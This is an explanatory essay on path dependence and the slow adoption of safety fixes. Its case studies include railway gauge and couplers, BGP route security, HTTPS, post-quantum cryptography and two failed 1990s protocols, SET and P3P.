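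David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, considered the three degrees "at best to be of limited usefulness". Puffert objects more specifically that most of the cases that interest historians involve poor foresight, and so belong to the second degree, but can still be very costly. He thinks Britain's small coal wagons may even qualify for the third.

Second-degree cases matter most for the timing of safety measures. If a technology's harms become visible only after people depend on it, Collingridge's dilemma arises even if nobody acted foolishly.

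### Railways, reactors and cars

Railway gauge offers broader evidence than the keyboard because many regions faced the same choice. *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830–1890* (Puffert, 2000) found that early railways followed different engineering traditions but also tried to match their neighbors' gauges. By the 1860s this had produced nine regions, each with a common gauge. As traffic between regions grew, railways had more to gain from using the same gauge, and the continent settled on 4 feet 8.5 inches.

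That gauge came from a mining tramway where the engineer George Stephenson had gained his early experience. He used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for others. Stephenson's rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches, and Puffert thinks the worldwide history of gauge would have been different if they had won. Wherever railways have since settled on a single gauge, it has been one of the earliest ones.

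North American railway companies removed most of their gauge mismatches, which interrupted long journeys, once through traffic became valuable. But Spain's gauge still differs from that of France, and an estimated cost of $5 billion has discouraged conversion. The standard gauge may also be too narrow, though this is a less expensive problem than the mismatches. Many engineers would choose a wider gauge if they could start again, but they do not think the gain would justify conversion. Puffert attributes these inefficiencies mainly to poor foresight, which makes them second-degree cases.

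Nuclear power shows how hard it is to prove that a rejected technology would have been better. The light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water, became the dominant civilian design. According to Puffert's summary of a 1990 study by the economist Robin Cowan, engineers adapted it from submarine reactors, and Cold War governments hurried it into use to demonstrate a peaceful purpose for nuclear technology. Experience with it then made it the sensible choice for each new plant. Cowan argued that other designs might have been better with equal development. There are scientific reasons to think so, but the alternatives never got as much development, so nobody knows how large the loss was, or whether there was one.

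Cowan also explained such outcomes with a general model, which Liebowitz and Margolis discuss. In it, each use of a technology improves it and reveals more about its merits. A buyer who tries an unfamiliar design bears the risk, but later buyers share the knowledge. Individual buyers may therefore experiment too little, whereas a central planner would consider the value of that knowledge. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this would be a third-degree case, since someone could in principle correct it.

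Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, looked for path dependence across many companies using car-industry patents from 80 countries. They separated "dirty" patents, for internal combustion engines, from "clean" ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles. A company's past innovation of each type predicted what it would work on later, as did the innovation around it. Research therefore tended to continue in the same direction, but companies shifted toward clean technology when they faced higher fuel prices, including tax.

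### Experiments with competing platforms

In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows which technology is better. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010) describes an experiment in which the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan put 80 participants into groups of four. Each group chose between two trading platforms over 15 periods, but only one platform, usually the worse one, was available for the first five.

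In one version, the four players would each earn 9 points per period, after access fees, if they all used the better platform and 7 if they all used the worse one. Anyone who switched alone would have nobody to trade with. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes Hossain and Morgan's finding that in 60 repetitions their subjects still "never got stuck on the inferior platform". Even when the better platform arrived second and charged a higher fee, it had 90% of the market after four periods.

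Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 participants and found that this success was fragile. Their groups also chose the better platform when the payoffs were unchanged. Heggedal and Helland then raised one payoff. Each group had two players of each type, like two buyers and two sellers. On one platform, a seller who had both buyers to themselves would now receive 24 points before fees instead of 13, as would a buyer who had both sellers. This advantage should not last, because the other seller would have no customers and therefore a strong reason to follow.

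Standard theory predicts that the change would make no difference, but players coordinated much less well after it. In the version where the worse platform was more expensive and had the head start, the better platform's share stayed below 30% in the last ten periods, compared with over 80% under the original payoffs. The groups did not settle on the worse platform either. In the final round, 27% of players changed platform from one period to the next with the larger payoff, compared with 4% without it. A head start for the worse platform also made players about 10 percentage points less likely to choose the better one.

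These experiments suggest that a small group can often escape an inferior technology when everyone knows the payoffs and can choose again every few minutes. They are much weaker evidence about established technologies, because the participants had no equipment to replace and no skills to relearn, whereas someone who has typed on QWERTY for years would have to retrain to switch layouts.

### When the benefit goes to other people

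The historical cases are much better evidence that change is slow and expensive than that lock-in is permanent. North American railways adopted a common gauge, Britain replaced its coal wagons, and higher fuel prices redirected carmakers' research. But even temporary lock-in can be very harmful. If a dangerous design takes 20 years to replace, people suffer from it for 20 years.

The sceptics expect change mainly because someone can profit by organizing it. In Arthur's example, technology B starts out worse than A but improves faster, and 100 adopters would get a total of 1,450 from A or 1,750 from B. An owner of B who foresees this can afford to outbid A's owner for the early adopters.

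Now suppose that B is worth more only because it is safer, and that a fifth of its value goes to strangers it protects. Its adopters receive only 1,400 of the 1,750, and its owner cannot charge them for the rest. Society would be better off by 300 with B, but A's owner can now outbid B's, even though both owners know exactly what B is worth. The profit motive fails because the people who benefit most from the switch are not customers.

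The evidence against lock-in hardly tests cases where the benefits go to people other than those choosing the technology. Faster typing benefits typists and their employers, longer recordings benefit the owners of video recorders, and the points in the laboratory went to the players themselves. Markets may correct mistakes fairly well when the users themselves benefit, yet still neglect safety infrastructure that protects strangers.

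The sceptics' argument applies to safety when one party bears enough of the harm. For example, a marketplace that refunds the victims of fraudulent AI agents would save money by getting sellers to adopt a safer system. When no party is in that position, private action may fail, and Liebowitz and Margolis warn that a problem it cannot solve "may not be remediable in any other way". Britain's coal wagons cast doubt on this as a general rule, because they disappeared only after nationalization.

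## How long does it take to add safety after adoption?

Three well-documented fixes each took roughly 12 to 25 years to get from a first version to most users: signed records for internet routing, encryption for web traffic and automatic couplers for American railway cars. In each case, much of the benefit went to people who did not pay for the change, so private action could well have failed. All three eventually spread, though some parts of the rollouts went much faster than others.

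### Internet routing

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, called autonomous systems. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about where to send traffic. According to Boston University's *Border Gateway Protocol and insecurity*, Yakov Rekhter and Kirk Lougheed sketched BGP on three napkins in January 1989 as a quick fix and did not expect anyone to use it maliciously.

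A network that holds a block of addresses announces the block to its neighbors. Each neighbor adds its own number to the announcement and passes it on. A distant network receives the block with a path, a list of networks ending with the one that claims to hold the addresses. When a router receives two paths to the same block, it follows its operator's rules, which often favor the shorter path. When one block lies inside another, the router uses the smaller block's path for the addresses in both. A company can use this to send part of its traffic by a different route, but a false announcement can also override a true one by listing a smaller block.

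Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Next Hop* that BGP does not verify whether the last network on a path is allowed to announce the addresses. Each network trusts its neighbor, which trusts its own neighbor, and so on back to the source. CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* calls this "transitive trust". A provider can limit the announcements it accepts from a customer, but a single provider that fails to do so can let a false route spread to everyone else.

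After Pakistan's government ordered internet providers to block YouTube, Pakistan Telecom set up its own machines with YouTube's addresses to catch any of its users who tried to reach the site, as *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008) describes. It could have filtered out the addresses instead. YouTube normally announced a block of 1,024 addresses. At 18:47 UTC on February 24, 2008, Pakistan Telecom announced a block of 256 inside it, and its provider, PCCW Global, passed the announcement on to the rest of the world. *YouTube Hijacking*, a study by Europe's address registry, RIPE NCC, found that the false route spread as far as it would within two minutes.

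YouTube responded after 80 minutes by announcing the same 256 addresses. The two routes were equally specific, so some routers still preferred the path to Pakistan. Eleven minutes later, YouTube announced the two halves of that block, with 128 addresses each. Routers that received these more specific routes preferred them, but not all routers did receive them. RIPE NCC later found that 105 of the networks feeding its monitors had received the route for YouTube's full block, while only 21 had received a route for one of the halves. The outage ended at 21:01, when PCCW Global withdrew the false route.

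Engineers already knew that a network could announce parts of the internet it did not control. *Pakistan Telecom hijacks YouTube* (2008) lists earlier cases, going back to the network AS 7007 in April 1997. Work on a remedy, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), began in 2006, and registries issued the first certificates in 2011, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026). *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) dates the core standard to 2012.

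RPKI has two parts, signing and checking. The holder of a block of IP addresses signs a record that names the network allowed to announce it and the smallest piece that network may announce separately. Other networks download these records, verify the signatures and give their routers a list to compare with incoming announcements. An announcement is valid if it matches a record, invalid if records cover the block but none matches, and unknown if no record covers it. Each network decides what to do with invalid routes.

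If YouTube had signed its block of 1,024 addresses in 2008 and allowed no smaller pieces, Pakistan Telecom's announcement would have been invalid, both because it came from the wrong network and because the piece was too small. Networks that checked could have dropped it, but they would also have dropped YouTube's emergency announcements, which were too small. If YouTube had allowed pieces of 256 addresses, its first response would have passed and its second would have failed. But allowing small pieces also lets an attacker who impersonates the rightful network announce them.

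Signing spread slowly at first. LACNIC, the registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, reports that 14.39% of routes under IPv4, the older addressing system, were valid in 2019. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) reported that a majority of IPv4 routes had signed records for the first time on May 1, 2024. IPinfo counted 54.0% of all routed blocks as valid in September 2025 and 70.3% in September 2026.

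Much of that last increase came from China. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* describes how the country's national registry published records for the big Chinese providers, raising coverage there from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026. A single record grew from 69 entries to 19,975. Outside China, the share of IPv4 addresses in valid routes rose by about five percentage points over the year, slightly less than in the year before. Because a central body could sign on behalf of many networks, China made in a few months a change that had taken the rest of the world more than a decade.

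Checking routes is much less common than signing them. In February 2026, only 26.6% of the points that APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry, measured worldwide were checking routes, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). Signing carries little risk, but a network that rejects invalid routes may cut its customers off from a legitimate site whose owner made a mistake in its records. Such mistakes are common. Kentik reports that North Korea took its own small network offline by signing its routes incorrectly.

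Checking routes also gives attackers a new target. In January 2024 an intruder logged in to Orange España's registry account with the password "ripeadmin" and changed its records, making many of the company's real routes invalid. Networks that checked routes then rejected these, and one route lost more than 80% of its reach. Legal terms are an obstacle too. Madory and Snijders think some networks decline to use records from ARIN, the North American registry, because they would first have to accept a lengthy agreement.

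Low adoption of checking is less serious than it looks because a few large networks protect many small ones. If a carrier refuses to pass on an invalid route, its customers never receive it, whether or not they check routes themselves. By April 2024, all but one of the largest carriers, those that buy no connections from anyone else, were rejecting invalid routes. IPinfo found in September 2026 that a typical valid block was visible at 596 monitoring points and a typical invalid one at two.

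The contrast between 596 and two probably overstates the protection, since many invalid routes are local errors that would not have traveled far anyway. Among invalid routes visible at ten or more points, Madory and Snijders found that average reach fell 24%, from 82.5 points in early 2022 to 62.5 in April 2024. Between April and July 2026, Tian and colleagues tested where traffic went, using address blocks under the newer system, IPv6. Fewer than 10% of their test paths led only to an invalid origin when another route was available, compared with about a quarter when none was.

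Even if every network signed its records and checked everyone else's, large gaps would remain. The records establish which network may announce a block of addresses, but not whether the path to that network is real. An attacker can invent a path that ends with the rightful network's number and pass the check. In *ARIN at CHI-NOG 13*, Mattke (2026) recalls asking ARIN's Brad Gorman what prevents this and being told, "Nothing."

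A newer kind of record lists the providers each network uses, so that others can recognize some impossible paths. Zhang (2026, *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them*) counted 4,139 of these records on November 16, 2026, so only a small fraction of networks had one. With BGPsec, a more thorough protocol, networks sign every step of the path, but the security information is lost if the path crosses even one network that has not adopted it. *Beyond origin validation* (Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, 2026) describes BGPsec as "essentially undeployed".

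Some failures involve no false claim. In May 2025 a network sent an announcement with a corrupted field. Some routers discarded the field, some passed it on and others reset their connections. Within ten seconds there had been more than 150,000 routing updates, and Starlink, Disney and other companies had disruptions. Servillo and colleagues point out that this broke none of the rules that RPKI checks.

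### Web encryption

HTTPS stops outsiders on the network from reading or altering the traffic between a browser and a website, and it lets the browser confirm that it has reached the right site (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017, *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*). The site proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that its operator controls the site's name. HTTPS does not ensure that the operator is honest, and fraudulent shops can have certificates too.

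Netscape, an early browser company, introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s, and online shops and banks adopted it to protect payments and passwords. Most other sites did without it for about two decades. In *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?*, Aertsen (2016) blames technical complexity and "adverse economic incentives". A site owner had to buy a certificate, install it and remember to renew it, while the risk of surveillance fell mainly on visitors. Helme writes in *The encrypted web is coming* that many hosting companies charged extra for HTTPS.

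Advertising also created a coordination problem. Browsers block insecure material on a secure page or warn about it, so a newspaper that switched to HTTPS when its advertising suppliers had not could lose advertisements or alarm its readers. Helme thought advertising was one of the biggest things holding sites back.

Within a few years, news of widespread surveillance and tampering persuaded many large websites to switch to HTTPS, and Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, made certificates free and automatic. A program on the web server proves that it controls the site's name, for example by placing a specified file on the site, then obtains the certificate and renews it without human help. Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015 and had more than 20 million active certificates by January 2017.

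Google ranked secure sites slightly higher in its search results. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning people who were about to enter passwords or card numbers on an insecure page. The White House ordered federal agencies to use HTTPS, and the government then overtook the private sector, according to *Tracking the U.S. government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017) by 18F, which was itself a federal technology office.

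The share of pages that Chrome users opened over HTTPS rose from between 30% and 45% in 2015 to between 95% and 99% around 2020. On desktop computers, it had passed half by February 2017. The digital-rights group EFF (2017) put the average at 66% by the end of that year. These figures depend on what researchers count. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who visit the same nine insecure sites from a secure search page. One opens each result in a new tab, and 10% of her page loads are secure. The other returns to the search page with the back button, which reloads it each time, so 50% of the page loads are secure.

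Popular sites also dominate the figures for secure browsing. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) found that most page visits were secure because a minority of popular sites had switched to HTTPS. In early 2017, when most desktop browsing was already secure, half of the top websites still did not use HTTPS by default, and most small ones did not support it at all.

It is unclear which measure did the most. HTTPS use on desktops rose by more than ten percentage points in 2016, before the browser warnings took effect, so the warnings cannot explain the whole rise, although site owners knew they were coming. The evidence for the federal rule is slightly clearer. Private sites had access to the same free certificates and faced the same browsers, but they were not required to adopt HTTPS, and they moved more slowly than government sites.

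Progress then stalled. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the last few percent still matter because an attacker needs only one insecure page load to gain a foothold. Some of the remaining cases are difficult. An address such as 192.168.0.1 refers to different devices on different home networks, so it has no single owner who could receive a certificate. In other cases, companies could have switched fairly easily but had never paid attention to the problem, partly because their insecure pages redirected visitors to secure ones before anyone noticed.

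Chrome's response shows why enforcement often has to come late. If half of all sites are insecure, a warning before every insecure visit would lead people to ignore the warnings or change browsers. By 2025, the median user in a trial of such warnings for public sites saw fewer than one a week. In October 2026, about three decades after HTTPS first appeared, Google turned the warnings on by default for everyone (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*).

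### Railway couplers and brakes

On American railways in the 1870s, a worker joining two freight cars usually had to stand between them as they rolled together. He guided an iron link on one car into a socket on the other and dropped in a pin to hold it. If he mistimed this, he could lose fingers or a hand, or be crushed. Stopping a freight train was dangerous too. Brakemen walked along the roofs of moving cars, even in the dark and in icy weather, to turn a brake wheel on each one.

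Inventors developed promising safety equipment early. George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869, which let the driver brake the cars from the locomotive. In 1873 Eli Janney patented a coupler with hooked jaws that locked when two cars met, so nobody had to stand between them. Passenger trains adopted air brakes fairly quickly because their cars mostly stayed with one company and a crash could kill paying customers. Freight trains kept the old equipment much longer.

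Freight cars spent much of their time on other companies' lines, coupled to other companies' cars. A railway that fitted automatic couplers gained little if the next car still had a link and pin, because a worker would have to join the two by hand. Air brakes had a similar problem, because the air passed through a pipe running the length of the train and a car without the pipe cut off the air to every car behind it.

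The financial incentive was also weak. New couplers and brakes cost money for every car, but an employer might pay little or nothing for a crushed hand, because courts often held that railway workers had accepted the risks of the job when they took it.

The technology was also less ready than the patent dates suggest. Inventors patented thousands of couplers, many of which could not connect with one another. In trials at Burlington, Iowa, in 1886 and 1887, air brakes gripped the front of long freight trains before the rear, so the rear cars slammed into those ahead. Westinghouse then developed a faster valve. At about the same time, the Master Car Builders' Association, an industry body, chose Janney's type of coupler as its standard. The patent's owners gave up their rights to the shape of the connecting surfaces, which let rival manufacturers make compatible couplers.

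Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act in March 1893. It required couplers that locked on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars. It also required enough power brakes on each train for the driver to control its speed without men working brakes on the roofs. Railways had until 1898 to comply, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator, later extended the deadline to August 1900. Under the act, a worker injured by an unlawful car no longer lost his claim merely because he had known of the danger.

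Most couplers were automatic by the late 1890s, and nearly all were soon after the final deadline. But days after that deadline, a brakeman named Johnson lost his hand in Utah while trying to join a locomotive to a dining car. Both had automatic couplers, but of different types that would not lock together. In *Johnson v. Southern Pacific* (1904), the Supreme Court ruled that the Act required couplers that would work with each other.

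The Supreme Court summarized the injury figures in *Norfolk & Western Railway v. Hiles* (1996). Coupling caused about 38% of accidents to railway workers between 1877 and 1887, but only 4% in 1902. Coupling accidents fell by about 80%, from nearly 11,000 in 1892 to just over 2,000 in 1902, even though the workforce grew. The new couplers probably caused most of this drop, since they changed the task in which these accidents happened.

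How much credit the law deserves is less certain, because the industry had its standard by 1888 and some railways were already converting. Railway work also remained very dangerous. According to Interstate Commerce Commission statistics, about one in 117 of the workers who ran the trains died on the job in 1889, and roughly one in 135 in 1902. People continued to die from collisions, falls and the effects of heavier traffic, which better couplers could not prevent.

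### Why some retrofits were faster

| Retrofit | Hazard known | Fix available | Most users had it | What moved them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing internet routes | By 1997 | 2011–2012 | 2024 | Low risk to the signer, and support from registries |
| Checking internet routes | By 1997 | 2011–2012 | Not by February 2026 | Large carriers, nearly all of which checked by 2024 |
| HTTPS | Mid-1990s | Mid-1990s; free and automatic from 2015 | 2017, by share of desktop browsing | Free certificates, browser makers and, for federal sites, a government order |
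| Automatic couplers | By the early 1870s | 1873; common standard by 1888 | Late 1890s | An industry standard and federal law |
| Air brakes on freight trains | By the early 1870s | About 1887 | Around 1900 | Federal law |

The length of each delay depends heavily on when you count the fix as first existing. HTTPS took more than 20 years from its invention to reach most desktop browsing, but just over a year from the opening of Let's Encrypt, when a good share of browsing already used it. Adopting automatic couplers took about 25 years from Janney's patent and about ten from the industry standard. Much of the delay came before users had a version that was cheap, easy to install and compatible with everyone else's. People could have done at least some of the work of producing such a version earlier, without first persuading the whole industry to switch.

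Routing provides the best evidence that private benefit matters, because signing and checking are parts of the same system that became available at about the same time. Signing its routes protects a company's own addresses at little risk, while checking routes mostly protects other people's addresses and may lose the company some of its own traffic. In February 2026 about 60% of routes were valid, while checking stood at 27%. The two percentages measure different things, but that alone doesn't explain such a large gap. Railway brakes show a similar pattern, since the same companies fitted them to passenger trains much sooner than to freight trains.

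A few powerful firms can make up for weak incentives if everyone else depends on them. A website cannot easily ignore Chrome, and a small network receives its routes from a carrier, so Google and the carriers could act without getting millions of site owners or thousands of small networks to all agree. No freight railway had this power, because each depended on cars belonging to many others. Even powerful firms can take a long time to act. Google waited until nearly all browsing was secure before it made its strictest warning the default.

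Legal requirements worked quickly once there was an established technology to require. Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act about five years after the industry settled on a standard coupler. A similar law in 1875 might have led railways to install incompatible automatic couplers that were as dangerous to join to one another as those in the Johnson case. Similarly, the White House could order agencies to adopt HTTPS because HTTPS already worked. Legislating before engineers have settled on a design is riskier, though legislators could require a result and leave the design open, as Congress largely did in 1893.

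How quickly a safety fix spreads seems to depend most on whether it is useful when only partly adopted. A website that adopts HTTPS protects its visitors right away, even if no other site does, and a carrier that rejects false routes does the same for its customers. With BGPsec and freight air brakes, one participant without them can defeat the protection for others, so nobody gains much by going first. This is an extreme version of the switching threshold that holds back any new protocol. The brakes became common after Congress required them, but BGPsec has never spread. Servillo and colleagues conclude that designers should treat partial adoption as the normal case. They also note that older and stronger proposals for securing BGP "went nowhere", while weaker ones that networks could adopt gradually made progress.

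The delays in the table probably understate the typical delay, because the table leaves out retrofits that were never completed. In *What the Internet Can Teach Us About AI* (Woods, 2026), David Clark, who helped design the internet, says that the problem of identity online was never fully solved. Email addresses roughly identify people, but impersonation is still easy half a century later. Clark sees the same problem with AI agents, since people have yet to settle how to identify an agent and whether someone it harms can sue.

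## What happened when protection was built early?

Building a protection before a harm is common does not guarantee that the protection will work or that anyone will use it. Cryptographers began replacing the internet's encryption long before any quantum computer could break it, and in December 2026 it became clear that companies would need the replacement sooner than they had planned. Two protections from the 1990s did much worse. Few shoppers used Secure Electronic Transaction, the card companies' system for safe online payment. P3P let browsers read websites' privacy policies, but thousands of sites ended up sending browsers incorrect policies.

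### The quantum threat and the search for a replacement

When a browser connects to a website, the two must agree on a secret key even though others may be listening. The site must also prove its identity with a digital signature. For decades both steps have relied on problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. RSA, for example, depends on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large prime numbers.

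In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, which uses the behavior of matter at very small scales, could solve these problems quickly. Nobody has built one that large. Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites, reported in *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) that the largest number a quantum computer had factored without cheating was 15.

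Protecting key exchange against quantum computers is more urgent than protecting signatures. An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a quantum computer exists, so a medical record that must stay secret for 20 years needs protection 20 years before then. Forging a website's signature is useful only during a live connection, so new signatures can wait until shortly before a quantum computer exists.

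The date when a quantum computer could break widely used encryption is very uncertain. In 2025 the researcher Craig Gidney used better software alone to reduce the estimated size of a machine that could break a common form of RSA from about 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, to less than one million. If the number of qubits doubles every 18 months, which Cloudflare called a wild guess, Gidney's work brought the date forward from 2052 to 2045.

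In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public competition to replace the vulnerable methods. Cryptographers anywhere could submit a design or attack someone else's. NIST received 82 submissions, narrowed them down over three rounds and in 2022 picked four to standardize. It published the first three standards in August 2024: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA performs worse but uses different mathematics, so it could remain secure if someone found a way to solve the lattice problems.

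One candidate, SIKE, shows why the public attacks were worthwhile. SIKE was slow, but its keys were very small, and in early July 2022 NIST advanced it to a fourth round as a possible later standard. Before the end of the month, the Belgium-based cryptographers Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it with an ordinary computer. *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, a post on NIST's public forum by Doge Protocol (2022), quoted their running time as about 62 minutes on a single processor core. A later version of their paper, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, reduced this to about ten minutes. The method behind SIKE had been public since 2011, and the attack used a theorem from 1997, so experts had overlooked the flaw for about a decade.

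Google and Cloudflare had already tried SIKE in real browsers, in an experiment that began in 2018. But they used it only in a hybrid, which combines a new method with an established one to produce a single key, so an attacker has to break both to learn the key. When SIKE failed, traffic recorded during the experiment was still as safe as ordinary web traffic.

Testing has continued since. NIST asked for more signature schemes and posted 40 submissions in July 2023. By February 2024, researchers had completely broken ten of them. AI models now find flaws too. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, another signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The work did not affect any production system.

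### From standard to everyday use

Post-quantum encryption was in one sense a retrofit, since HTTPS already protected nearly all web browsing, and it was early only relative to the harm it was meant to prevent. Once the part that protects keys was ready, it spread quickly. Chrome turned it on by default for desktop users in March 2024, a few months before NIST's final standards. By late October 2025 it covered more than half of the human traffic that Cloudflare handled. Cloudflare's *The post-quantum EO is an important milestone* (2026) put the share of browser traffic at over two-thirds by June 2026.

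Most people did nothing except accept a software update. A browser and a server can add the new method independently, and they use it whenever both have it. Progress was slower where more people had to act. In 2025, only 3.7% of the customer-run servers behind Cloudflare's network supported the new method.

Inertia still delayed the work. At its lowest security level, ML-KEM sends 1,568 bytes to agree on a key, while the method most browsers used before sends 64. A browser's opening message had almost always fit in one network packet. The rules allowed longer messages, but some equipment between browsers and servers could not handle them, so connections failed. Chrome's engineers had to contact the makers of this equipment. Cloudflare thinks Chrome would have begun its rollout about five years earlier without this problem.

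Signatures are much further behind. In October 2025 no public website had a post-quantum certificate, and in June 2026 only Cloudflare's early pilots used post-quantum signatures. The new signatures are large, and browsers, servers and certificate authorities all have to upgrade before a site can rely on them.

Even the new standards soon had an installed base. Almost all the engineers deciding how to store ML-DSA's private keys preferred a 32-byte format, from which a computer can work out the full key. But some vendors had already created keys in a longer format and thrown the short version away, so the engineers allowed the short format, the long one and a combination of both. They took almost a year to settle this and one other choice.

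### The discoveries of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. US agencies said AI companies had made discoveries that affected some cryptography already in use. The next day, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported in The Record that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considered the discovery new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

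On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

Cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers, but AI doing mathematics had unexpectedly made the new standards more urgent. It is not public whether an attacker would need a quantum computer to exploit the weaknesses, and Whitehouse declined to say. The new standards help in either case because they avoid the vulnerable mathematics. A narrower defense, such as longer RSA keys to keep ahead of early quantum computers, might not have helped.

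There was some luck in this too. On November 30, Anthropic had disclosed a separate result, a theoretical quantum attack on the type of lattice problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that the attack would need far more computation against the actual standards than earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. But CIRG expected the attack to improve, and recommended continuing the switch, using hybrids, and making individual schemes easy to replace.

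Cryptographers had already had a scare about lattices in April 2024, when Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm for some related problems. Experts took ten days to find the error that invalidated it. If AI models had instead found a practical attack on lattices, the most widely used algorithms from NIST's competition would have offered little protection. NIST has chosen a backup for ML-KEM called HQC, which uses different mathematics but is slower and sends much more data.

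Even with a standard available, not everyone was using it. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their target for finishing the switch in their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic, but his agency still gives organizations until the end of 2030 to switch their highest-priority systems. A US executive order from June 2026 gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to replace key agreement in their most sensitive systems, and until the end of 2031 to replace signatures.

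If a system adopts the new method but still accepts the old one, an attacker may be able to force connections back to the old one. Cloudflare gives the example of SSLv3, an old version of web encryption that servers had kept for compatibility. Researchers published a serious attack on it in 2014, but disabling it across servers took years. The executive order directs agencies to "transition" without specifying whether that includes disabling the old cryptography.

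The main benefit of starting early was time. NIST took eight years to go from its call for designs to published standards. If it had started in December 2026 and taken as long, the standards would have arrived in late 2034. AI might have sped up the mathematics, but engineers would still have had to find and fix the equipment that could not handle the new messages.

### Secure Electronic Transaction

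Visa and Mastercard announced Secure Electronic Transaction (SET) in 1996 and published the first full version in 1997, with help from IBM, Microsoft, Netscape and others. Few people shopped online then, and the card companies worried that fear of fraud would keep the number low.

HTTPS protected a card number only on its way to the shop, where a dishonest employee or an intruder could then steal it. HTTPS also didn't show that the person typing the number was the cardholder. SET addressed both problems. A buyer installed a program called a wallet and got a bank certificate that tied the card account to a key for signing purchases. Shops also needed certificates, so that the wallet could check that they were allowed to take cards.

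The wallet split each purchase into an order, which listed the goods, and a payment instruction, which contained the card number. It encrypted the payment instruction so that only the payment gateway, a computer acting for the shop's bank, could read it. The shop could fill the order without seeing the card number, and the bank could process the payment without learning what the customer had bought.

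This separation created an opening for fraud, because a shop might attach a customer's payment to a different order. SET prevented this with a "dual signature". The wallet computed a hash of each part, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. It then joined the two hashes, hashed the result and signed it:

signature = Sign( H( H(payment) + H(order) ) )

Here H is the hash function, and the plus sign means placing one hash after the other. The shop received the order and the hash of the payment, while the gateway received the payment and the hash of the order. Each could rebuild the combined hash and check it against the signature. If the shop later claimed the customer had ordered something else, the hashes would not match.

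This was much better protection than HTTPS offered, but it required far more work from everybody. Anyone with a browser could already type a card number into a secure page. To use SET, a buyer had to install the wallet, apply for a certificate and then shop from the computer that held it. American law already limited a cardholder's liability for unauthorized charges to $50, so most buyers had little reason to bother.

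Shops had more to gain, since they usually bore the loss when a cardholder denied making an online purchase. But they had to buy new software and connect it to their bank, and a shop that insisted on SET would have turned away nearly everyone, because hardly any customers had wallets. Some shops also used card numbers to keep track of customers, and SET let banks send the numbers back to them, which gave up part of the protection.

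The card companies ran the payment network and could have pressed much harder for SET, but that would have risked the online sales that earned them and their banks fees. By the early 2000s they had largely abandoned it. Visa's next system, 3-D Secure, needed no wallet. The buyer's bank asked for a password on a web page, and participating shops could usually pass the cost of fraud to the bank. This gave shops a direct reason to adopt it, and it spread much further than SET, although many shops complained that the extra step drove customers away.

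### P3P

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, began work on the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 1997 because hardly anybody reads privacy policies. It published the final version in 2002. A website would state, in a file that software could read, what data it collected, why, who would receive the data and how long the site would keep it. Users would set their preferences once, and their browsers would compare these with each site's policy.

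Few people ever used P3P in this full form. Microsoft's Internet Explorer 6, released in 2001, relied mainly on an abbreviated version called a compact policy. This was a string of short codes that a site sent with a cookie, a small piece of data that lets a site recognize a returning browser. A code might mean that the site shared data with other companies. By default, Internet Explorer blocked cookies from third parties, such as advertisers, if they had no compact policy or the policy listed certain uses of personal data.

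Most people browsed with Internet Explorer in the early 2000s, so websites had a strong reason to send a compact policy. They had much less reason to make it accurate, because Internet Explorer could not check whether a policy was true. The browser also ignored any code it did not recognize, so a policy made entirely of meaningless codes contained nothing that would cause it to block the cookie.

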